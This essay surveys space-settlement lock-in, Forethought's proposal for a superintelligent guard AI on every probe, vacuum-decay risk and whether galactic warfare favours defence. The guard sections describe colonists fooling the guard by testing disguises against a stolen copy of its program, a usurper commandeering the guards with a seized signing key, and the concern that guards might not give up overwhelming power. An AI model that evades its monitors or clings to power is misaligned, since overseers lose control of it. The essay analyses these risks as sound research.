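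Lock-in also becomes more likely over time. Karnofsky points out that an open society has to avoid it again and again, while a society that wants it may need only a few years to achieve it. If the chance of entering a permanent state were 1 in 1,000 per century, the probability of entering one within a million years would be more than 99.99 per cent. A society could try to reduce that chance, for example by protecting diversity and free debate, but those protections would also have to last. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some stability may be necessary to prevent a worse kind. Hanson worries that a central power strong enough to provide that stability could itself impose the kind it was meant to prevent.

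If many independent groups send out colonists before anyone has united them, global coordination may become permanently impossible. Finnveden and colleagues count this as a form of lock-in too.

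## A guard AI on every space probe

Scattered colonies could still live under common rules if every probe carried a way to enforce them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that each probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, which would enforce a few rules at its destination and otherwise let the colonists live as they liked. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. The essay develops a passing remark in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

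The guard would prevent crimes instead of punishing them. If one power conquered an inhabited galaxy, the neighbours might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response, and each would prefer to leave the fighting to somebody else. A guard in the conqueror's star system could stop an invasion fleet from leaving.

### What the guard would enforce

The rules are few, but enforcing them takes a lot of information.

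| The guard would prevent | It would have to watch |
|---|---|
| Probes leaving without a copy of the guard | Every launch |
| Wasteful races and the seizure of other people's stars | The speed and destination of each probe |
| Acts that could destroy other star systems | Large industrial sites and experiments |
| Suffering on an astronomical scale | What the colony's computers are running |
| Challenges to the guard itself | Industrial growth and new superintelligences |

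Forethought adds two optional duties. The guard might collect taxes for public goods, such as research or defence against aliens, and enforce contracts between star systems if both sides asked it to. Suppose Earl on Earth agrees to run computers that do nothing but feel pleasure, and in return Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From Earth, the two kinds of computer would probably look the same, and Andy could cheat for two million years before the news reached Earl. A guard in Andromeda could check what Andy was running.

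### The vulnerable universe hypothesis

The rule against racing is a response to Hanson's race for speed. Forethought fears that the winners would have "locust" values, aiming only to acquire and consume. Forethought is unsure how much energy the race would waste, because nobody knows whether a colony could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to launch probes with it.

If defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, most colonies have little to fear from conquest. But a colony that tortured vast numbers of digital minds would be equally safe from anyone who wanted to stop it. Easy defence also gives no protection against the "vulnerable universe hypothesis", the idea that one reckless civilization could destroy all the others within its reach. Jordan Stone described this danger in a post, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog later named the hypothesis, and Stone's *Introduction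 to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* discusses possible solutions. Stone puts the probability that such dangers are real at between 20 and 70 per cent, "depending on the day". Stone worries about vacuum decay, self-copying killer machines, faster-than-light attacks, and ideas so harmful they would ruin any civilization that learned of them.

Stone thinks such a disaster becomes almost inevitable if civilizations are powerful, numerous and different from each other. Removing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger. The nightwatchman removes the power to do this kind of harm and leaves the colonies numerous and different. Stone also notes that advanced civilizations might all reach similar moral views, or at least all decide not to destroy everything, which would make the disaster less likely.

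### Could anyone trigger vacuum decay?

Vacuum decay is possible only if empty space is "metastable", meaning that it is not in its lowest possible energy state. A bubble of the lower-energy state would collapse if it were below a certain size, because its surface would require more energy than its volume released. A larger bubble would grow, and its wall would soon be moving at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached with almost no warning.

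Physicists disagree about whether anyone could start such a bubble. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues contacted 105 researchers and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents put the probability that our vacuum is metastable at 45.6 per cent, but their answers ranged from about zero to 95 per cent. The Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, implies that the vacuum is metastable, but the respondents disagreed about whether to trust the theory at energies far beyond any experiment.

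The 20 respondents then estimated the probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven answered 0 per cent, some because they thought the hot early universe would already have triggered it. Five answered 90 per cent or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilization can do anything physics allows. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 per cent. That must be too low, since those five answers alone would bring the average to at least 22.5 per cent, and an average is a poor summary of such divided answers anyway.

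In *Destroying the universe*, Damon Binder puts the chance that a galactic civilization could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at about 25 per cent. The most familiar route involves the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. This route would take less than a kilojoule, less than a person uses to climb a flight of stairs, but a very large number of Higgs particles would have to converge on one tiny region in a precisely coordinated wave. Even an accelerator 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon would only supply particles of the right energy, and nobody knows how to arrange them into such a wave. Another route uses microscopic black holes and might require an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Most of the 25 per cent comes from unknown physics, for which nobody can say what machine would be needed.

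How much surveillance a guard needs depends on how large the device must be. The guard could spot an accelerator ten million kilometres long without reading anyone's messages. If a much smaller device would work, the guard would have to inspect ordinary laboratories as well.

### The same program at every star

Two copies of a guard will reach the same verdict on the same case without exchanging messages, however far apart they are, if they have the same memories and information and the program makes no random choices. People on Earth could run a copy to find out how the guard at a distant star would rule on any situation they could describe. One contributor to *Probability of s-risk*, an online discussion of how likely extreme suffering is in the future, compares such copies to an ant colony. Each copy would deal with its own star system, but they could respond to an invasion together because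 they shared values and protocols.

The method fails when the guards have different information. Suppose two colonies are 20 light-years apart, with an unclaimed star halfway between them, and the rules give a star to whoever launches a probe towards it first. Both colonies launch in the same year. Each guard approves its colony's launch because it has no record of the other, which won't reach it for 20 years. Both copies have followed the same rule correctly but approved conflicting claims.

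When the probes meet, the guards on board can compare records and apply a tie-break already in their program. The tie-break must specify whose clock to use, because under relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant launches came first.

Experience causes a longer-lasting problem. After 10,000 years, two guards will have different memories, and if they learn from those memories, they will no longer run quite the same program. A guard that never learned would stay predictable, but the colonists would keep learning and might eventually outwit it.

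### Could colonists remove or deceive it?

Forethought accepts that even a guard with minimal duties must be stronger than everyone else in its star system. It would keep a decisive strategic advantage by monitoring industry and making sure any new superintelligence was either loyal to it or unable to interfere. This should be easy at first, when the whole colony is a single probe. But if the colony's industry grew a millionfold, the guard would have to expand its own forces or keep control of something the colonists couldn't do without, such as the manufacture of computers.

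Stone discusses a system, suggested by Jacob Watts, that would watch for dangerous projects and alert others instead of using force itself. It might work inside a star system with several strong and honest powers. But help from the nearest star would take more than eight years to arrive, which is too slow if the colony has nearly finished its weapon.

Colonists who couldn't overpower the guard might try to fool it. If they obtained a copy of its program, they could test thousands of disguises for a forbidden project until the copy approved one. Identical guards would have the same weakness, and the colonists could radio instructions for exploiting it to other star systems.

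Forethought hopes to prevent this with backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Such a proof can't guarantee that the specification covers every trick or that the guard's cameras show what is there. The proof would also need to be far stronger than any now available for AI systems. Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all civilizations and all future time to be well below one. With guards in 100 billion star systems for a billion years, each guard's chance of failing in a given century would have to be far less than one in a billion billion.

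Using several designs would stop one bug from disabling every guard, but Forethought points out that it would also raise the chance that at least one design was flawed. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. With a single design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every system is unguarded. With a hundred designs, each used in a hundredth of the systems, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 63 per cent, though usually only a small part of the galaxy would be affected. A single design is better against vacuum decay, because one unguarded system could be enough to cause it, while many designs are better against cruelty, which does more harm the more systems it spreads to.

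### Correcting a rule after the ships have left

The founders might forbid something harmless or fail to forbid something terrible. Forethought would let the guards accept new instructions from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote by everyone or the discovery of a new way to destroy the universe. Sending a proposal to a colony 10,000 light-years from Earth, collecting its votes and announcing the result there would take 30,000 years, and a bad rule would stay in force there the whole time. A correction could never reach colonies beyond the causal horizon.

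A warning about a new danger could travel no faster than light. Distant colonists might make the same discovery before the warning arrived, and their guard wouldn't know to stop them. Forethought expects few such surprises, since science will probably have advanced a long way before anyone leaves. Stone is less confident and guesses that at least half of the dangers on this scale are still undiscovered.

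The guards must also decide whose instructions to obey. A digital signature could prove that a message came from the government on Earth, but not that the government was still legitimate. If a dictator seized the signing key, every guard within reach might become part of an occupying army. Colonies could protect themselves by requiring local consent to any change, but then a colony could block a ban that everyone else needed. Forethought recognizes the general problem that rules may stop moral progress if they are too hard to change, but the wrong people may rewrite them if they are too easy to change.

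It would be safer to find mistakes in the rules before anyone leaves the solar system. A commenter on *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests giving people ten times more resources, seeing what goes wrong, and repeating this several times first. That would test the rules where corrections take hours, but it couldn't show how a colony would behave after 10,000 years alone.

Forethought also suggests that the guards could switch themselves off at the start of what Ord calls the era of isolation, so that most lives would be free of surveillance. A disaster could still destroy the whole group of galaxies where it began, and nothing would prevent extreme suffering. The plan also relies on the guards to give up overwhelming power when nobody could force them to.

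### Who controls the launches?

A single fast, self-copying probe launched without a guard could found colonies without guards. Everyone able to launch such a probe must therefore accept the requirement, including anyone living on an asteroid or a distant moon. Forethought doesn't say who would impose it. A world government could, or the major powers could agree by treaty to inspect each other's launches and stop anyone who refused. They would also have to agree on the guard's rules.

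Forethought would let probes leave without a guard if they are very slow or can't copy themselves, though nobody knows exactly at what point a probe becomes dangerous. According to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, guards sent later might still overtake the first settlers, who would be unlikely to hurry on to another star. Forethought thinks it would be unwise to rely on catching up later, because a colony might already be able to outrun or overpower the guards.

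No such agreement exists, and governments have begun to announce their own ambitions in space. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”*, reports that Trump issued a proclamation on 3 November about settling the solar system and beyond. Forethought expects people to see the need for guards before the first dangerous probes leave, but admits this isn't guaranteed.

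### A singleton with very few rules

The guards would form a singleton in Bostrom's sense as long as they all worked. They would enforce a single code, suppress any challenge to it, decide who may claim which stars, and perhaps collect taxes. They would resemble the discreet enforcer he imagined.

This singleton would be fragile if defence is easy. If one guard failed, the others might be unable to retake its star system or stop unguarded probes from spreading to empty stars nearby, which would leave the singleton with a rival it couldn't remove.

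Forethought calls the plan a lock-in event and thinks it may be close to the least lock-in that could prevent a catastrophe. Colonists could choose their government, religion and economy, and could change their minds and bodies. But they could not hide anything from the guard that might be relevant to its rules. Some of those rules are broader than they look. Property rights in stars would make the first division of the galaxy permanent unless the owners agreed to change it. A ban on astronomical suffering would require the guard to judge which computer programs can suffer and how much suffering is too much.

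The plan mainly protects the freedom of colonies, not of the individuals in them. Forethought says the inhabitants of a star system should govern themselves however they wish, but its rules don't forbid dictatorship or guarantee anyone the right to leave. A dictator who kept cruelty below the guard's threshold could rule indefinitely, and guards in neighbouring systems would stop anyone from sending an army to help the dictator's subjects.

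## War between two galaxies

Even if settlement leaves many independent powers, one of them might conquer the rest, so a singleton could form long after the ships had scattered. This depends largely on whether attacking or defending takes fewer resources over great distances.

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between a civilization in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. The two sides have about equal resources, and each can use the energy of its whole galaxy and has discovered every possible technology. Neither can send anything faster than light. Millidge concludes that the war would be defence-dominant, meaning that defending would take far fewer resources than attacking successfully. The attacker could use beams of light, fast projectiles or invasion fleets, but each has a serious weakness.

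### Beams aimed with old information

An attacker in Andromeda could aim the lasers around its stars at one small region of the Milky Way. Millidge puts their combined power at 10³⁵ watts. The defender would get no warning, since nothing travels faster than light. Building the lasers wouldn't reveal the attacker's plans either, because they could also send power between stars in peacetime.

A beam fired from one galaxy at another would be hard to aim. Attackers in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so they must predict where a target will be 5 million years after the light they see left it. They can do this for stars and for machines that stay close to stars, but not for a habitat that changes course at random. They could widen the beam to cover every place the habitat might have reached, but this would weaken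 the beam.

| Habitat's change of speed | Greatest distance from its predicted position | Strength of a 10³⁵-watt beam that covers the whole area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 160 billion km | 940 times sunlight at the Earth |
| 100 metres per second | 1.7 light-years | about a tenth of sunlight |
| 1 km per second | 17 light-years | about a thousandth of sunlight |

If the attacker used a whole galaxy's lasers against the habitat, the habitat could survive by changing its velocity by a few hundred metres per second, though not by a single gentle push. Today's spacecraft can already make a change that large.

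### Errors in the beam calculation

Light spreads out as it travels, and the wider the transmitter, the less it spreads. A round transmitter of width D, using light of wavelength λ, illuminates a spot at distance L with a radius of about

r = 1.22 λL/D.

Millidge suggests that transmitters thousands of kilometres wide could focus on a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a 300 km spot would need a transmitter almost 100 million km wide, which is about 0.65 astronomical units (0.65 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Millidge also says that making out details 1 km across in Andromeda would take an array of telescopes 100 astronomical units wide. That figure should have revealed the mistake in the transmitter size, because the same formula applies to both.

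*The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search* (Thomas, LeBaron and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a search for alien laser signals, calculates that a 10 km array in Andromeda would light up a spot about 10 astronomical units across in the Milky Way. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge, calls for a transmitter 100 to 1,000 astronomical units wide, which is at least 150 times as wide as a 300 km spot requires.

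Millidge also writes that the beam would vaporize the Earth in 10 microseconds, and Wiblin says "a few microseconds" in a 2026 video about the analysis. Both times are too short. Overcoming the gravity that holds the Earth together takes about 2 × 10³² joules, which a beam of 10³⁵ watts would deliver in 2 milliseconds. Millidge's estimate that 99.9 per cent of the power would arrive is also too high. Dust in the two galaxies could block nearly half of it, based on figures from Thomas and colleagues.

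Even with these corrections, the beam could destroy a planet. A civilization that surrounded its stars with machines could build the larger transmitter, which would have about 3 per cent of the area of a complete sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance. It would be hard to build, because all its parts would have to keep their light waves in step and it would have to be nearly solid. Most of the light from an array with wide gaps would miss the central spot. A transmitter only 3,000 km wide could still destroy the Earth. Its beam would cover a circle 10 million km in radius, but if the beam carried 10³⁵ watts, the Earth would absorb enough energy to break apart in about an hour and a half.

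Millidge's conclusion still holds too, because it depends on the defender's ability to move out of the way. But the critique rules out one shelter that Millidge suggests, the region behind a black hole, because the hole's gravity would bend light around it and focus some of the beam on anyone hiding there.

### Projectiles and invasion fleets

A projectile can carry sensors and engines, so it can find a moving target and steer towards it. It doesn't need explosives. *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen 2013), a paper on deterrence between civilizations, states that one tonne moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as 131 billion tonnes of TNT, about twenty times the paper's estimate for all the nuclear weapons on Earth.

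But a projectile travels slower than light, so the defender can see it before it arrives. The warning time is the projectile's travel time minus the travel time of its light.

| Distance at which the defender could first see it | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light-years (at launch) | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 1,000 light-years | 110 years | 10 years |
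| 1 light-year | 41 days | 4 days |
| 1 light-hour | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |

The defender can deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. Space is so empty that a projectile pushed slightly off course will almost certainly hit nothing. Suppose the defender sees one a light-year away, approaching at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and fires a laser immediately. The beam will reach the projectile about three weeks before impact, when a sideways push of half a metre per second is enough to make it miss by 1,000 km. If the defender first sees it a light-hour away, the push has to be nearly 5 km per second. The laser can also blind the projectile's sensors so that it can't correct its course.

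Much therefore depends on early detection. To avoid it, an attacker could make projectiles cold and dark, surround them with decoys, or have each one split into many smaller ones near the end of the journey. Millidge still expects the defender to have the advantage, because hardly anything natural between the galaxies is so large and so fast. The projectiles would also run into gas and dust when they entered the Milky Way. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, put the safe speed for a spacecraft inside a galaxy at about 64 per cent of the speed of light. But Millidge admits that the defender might not always win.

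An invasion fleet has to slow down before it can land. If its engines expelled exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, a fleet arriving at half the speed of light would need about 240 tonnes of fuel to stop each tonne of ship. The exhaust would point towards the defenders and could be visible for thousands of years. Ships could save fuel by braking with magnetic sails that drag against the thin gas between the galaxies, but the drag would make them glow.

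Millidge thinks invaders would have a chance only after a long bombardment. They would probably be small self-copying probes that settled in wrecked parts of the galaxy and built weapons there. Their information about nearby targets would be only hundreds or thousands of years old, while the attacker back home would have to wait 5 million years to learn whether its first beam had hit anything.

### Neighbouring stars and satellites

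Distance gives the defender time and makes the attacker's information out of date. Both advantages shrink when the two sides are close together.

| | Stars 10 light-years apart | Milky Way and Andromeda |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when a beam arrives | 20 years | 5 million years |
| Transmitter needed for a spot 300 km in radius | about 400 km wide | almost 100 million km wide |
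| How far a target can move after changing speed by 1 km per second | 630 million km | 17 light-years |
| Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | 13 months | 280,000 years |

Millidge therefore considers attack and defence "much more finely balanced" between neighbouring stars, or between factions in one galaxy, with a small advantage to defence. A habitat could still protect itself by moving. If an attacker spread the entire output of a Sun-like star over the area that the table shows a target could reach, the beam would be about a fifth as strong as sunlight at the Earth. But a planet or a large power station would be an easy target.

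In space near Earth, attack may well be easier than defence. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that defenders in space lose the advantages they usually have on land, where they can hide, fortify their positions and stay close to their supplies. Kleitz thinks the best defence is an immediate counterattack, but adds that deterrence and arms control could still prevent a war. An article in The Space Review takes the opposite view, citing the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who considered defence the stronger form of war. It blames the belief that attack is stronger for weaknesses in American space strategy.

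Beliefs about this balance can also reinforce themselves. In *Space*, an article for the American military, Townsend (2018) explains that these beliefs shape a country's doctrine, which determines what equipment the country buys, and the equipment then makes the beliefs look correct.

None of this contradicts Millidge. Satellites follow predictable orbits a fraction of a light-second from their enemies, so distance doesn't protect them as it protects a galaxy. This difference suggests that force is more likely to unite a planet or a solar system than a group of galaxies.

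### Thinking fast or surviving

Protecting a civilization from distant beams makes it less efficient. The most efficient design might be to surround bright stars with solar collectors and put the computers close together, since fast minds have to be compact. But this would give an attacker a few valuable targets whose positions it could predict millions of years ahead.

Millidge's cautious defender would instead take the hydrogen out of its stars and divide it among billions of habitats, each with enough fuel to last for billions of years. The habitats would change course every few thousand years, and hidden factories would replace any that were lost, so attacks would do little lasting damage.

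The defender has to scatter before any attack, because it can't detect a light-speed beam until the beam arrives. Scattering slows its communication throughout peacetime, even if war never comes. If two habitats are a light-year apart, a question and its answer take two years.

A compromise would be to keep each mind compact but mobile. Millidge suggests sending planet-sized computers along unpredictable paths and beaming power to them. Changing the speed of a computer as heavy as the Earth by 1 km per second would take at least as much energy as the Sun gives off in two hours, which a civilization with a whole galaxy of stars could supply. Individual minds could then think quickly, but the civilization as a whole would be slow.

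Dispersal also makes a galaxy harder to govern. A central authority couldn't easily inspect or punish habitats it couldn't find. It might give each habitat a secret timetable of movements and keep a copy, but an enemy who stole the timetables would know where to aim. A ruler who feared rebellion more than invasion might therefore concentrate the population around a few stars, even though this would leave it more exposed to attack from outside.

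### The case for striking first

Gwern, a writer on technology and statistics, is much more pessimistic in *Colder Wars*, arguing that the conditions that made a nuclear first strike tempting are worse in space. Early in the Cold War, some American strategists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. Nuclear weapons could devastate every target at once, and the victim had little warning and no real defence. In space, an attacker could come from any direction and could throw comets, asteroids or even moons.

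Gwern grants that planets can have thicker armour and bigger lasers than any ship. But a large asteroid could carry lasers too, and would only need to survive until it hit the planet.

Deterrence may also fail because a victim can't retaliate without knowing who attacked it. On Earth, investigators could trace a nuclear bomb by its fallout. An asteroid from the victim's own solar system might contain no clue to who had pushed it. One power could even steal an asteroid from a second and throw it at a third, which might then retaliate against the second.

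Some of these weapons are less practical than others. Accelerating Halley's Comet to half the speed of light would take at least as much energy as the Sun gives off in two hours. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton, another of Gwern's examples, would take about 25,000 years of the Sun's output. The argument also assumes that the victim has nearly everything on one planet, which is true of us but not of a civilization that has taken Millidge's precautions.

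Korhonen thinks that even a vulnerable victim would be dangerous to attack. To escape punishment, an attacker must identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking anyone else. An attacker who was 95 per cent sure of meeting each condition would still have an 18.5 per cent chance of suffering a counterattack (1 − 0.95⁴). At 90 per cent, the chance would be 34 per cent.

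The attacker's information would be centuries old by the time its weapons arrived, and the victim might have founded colonies in the meantime. A few survivors could also recover quickly by cosmic standards. A population of 5,000 growing by 1 per cent a year would reach 7 billion in about 1,400 years, though Korhonen gives half that time.

Korhonen's calculation assumes that someone can identify the attacker, which Gwern doubts. Whether they can probably depends on the distance. In a crowded galaxy, thousands of suspects could be within range of a stolen asteroid. A beam from Andromeda would point back to Andromeda, leaving few other suspects.

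Neither argument implies that the Earth is safe today. Millidge points out that any powerful civilization nearby could have seen signs of life here for hundreds of millions of years. The Earth's survival is some evidence that no such civilization wants to destroy it.

### Would conquest pay?

Millidge argues that the attacker in a war between galaxies would lose more than it could gain. Even an AI whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy. Only an attacker that hated its neighbour, or wanted to change how its neighbour lived, would have a reason to fight.

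Carl Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that attacking over such distances takes a lot of resources, but that the attacker could gain enormously because stars release their energy so slowly. If capturing a star used a thousand years of another star's output and the conqueror then held it for a billion years, the conqueror would get back a million times the energy it used. But the defender might respond by using up everything it has first, for example by dropping its stars into black holes and fighting with the energy released, which would leave the attacker with little to gain. Shulman didn't claim to know whether these considerations favour the attacker or the defender overall.

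The most important gap in Millidge's argument is that an attack that takes a lot of resources can still be worthwhile if it succeeds. To deter it, the defender must also be able to make success very unlikely or leave the winner with little. Millidge's dispersed habitats might do both, since they would be hard to hit and would already have removed the stars' hydrogen, which an invader would want.

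The assumption that the two sides are equal also matters. Suppose a successful attack takes a hundred times the resources of the defence it must overcome. A single galaxy would then be safe from a rival of equal size, but perhaps not from a power that had already settled a thousand empty galaxies. Such a power could grow without fighting anyone and then absorb its smaller neighbours.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about this because of agents with the "locust" values that Forethought fears. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), he expresses surprise at how many people are confident that space warfare favours the defender. If it doesn't, locusts could force everyone else into an arms race. Two powers that dislike wasting resources on weapons might agree to stop, but locusts wouldn't want to.

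One commenter on the talk thought defence was about 80 per cent likely to have the advantage, since whoever reaches a region first can protect it with a small part of their resources. The commenter had some doubt because the most efficient giant structures may be too slow to dodge. If so, a civilization would have to do without them to stay defensible, even if nobody ever attacked.

### First settlers keep what they take

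If Millidge is right, the galaxies will be divided among whoever settled them first, perhaps after short wars where two groups of colonists arrived at about the same time. No single conqueror will unite them. Wiblin calls the result a "stable patchwork", produced by a land grab that might last only a few million years.

Such a peace could begin with a race to colonize. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) argues that civilizations able to travel between galaxies would have to colonize every planet they could reach in self-defense. Arriving first matters more when a galaxy is easier to hold. A power that waited might find the nearest galaxies already occupied, though Ord sees little need to hurry.

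Distance would therefore prevent a universal singleton but protect many local ones. A power that controlled the whole Milky Way would have little to fear from Andromeda, and nobody beyond its causal horizon could attack it at all.

A galaxy's ruler would be less safe from its own subjects than from an invader. Millidge assumes that each galaxy has a fairly unified AI civilization whose parts don't develop different goals. If that assumption is wrong, rebels inside the galaxy would have advantages that an invader from Andromeda would lack, including recent information, short supply lines and perhaps their neighbours' support. An outside power might do better to encourage a revolt than to send a fleet, though its advice would be millions of years out of date.

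If the ruler kept its subjects under control, the defences that stopped conquerors would also prevent outsiders from freeing them. The subjects would have to live under whichever power had settled their galaxy first, or overthrow it themselves.
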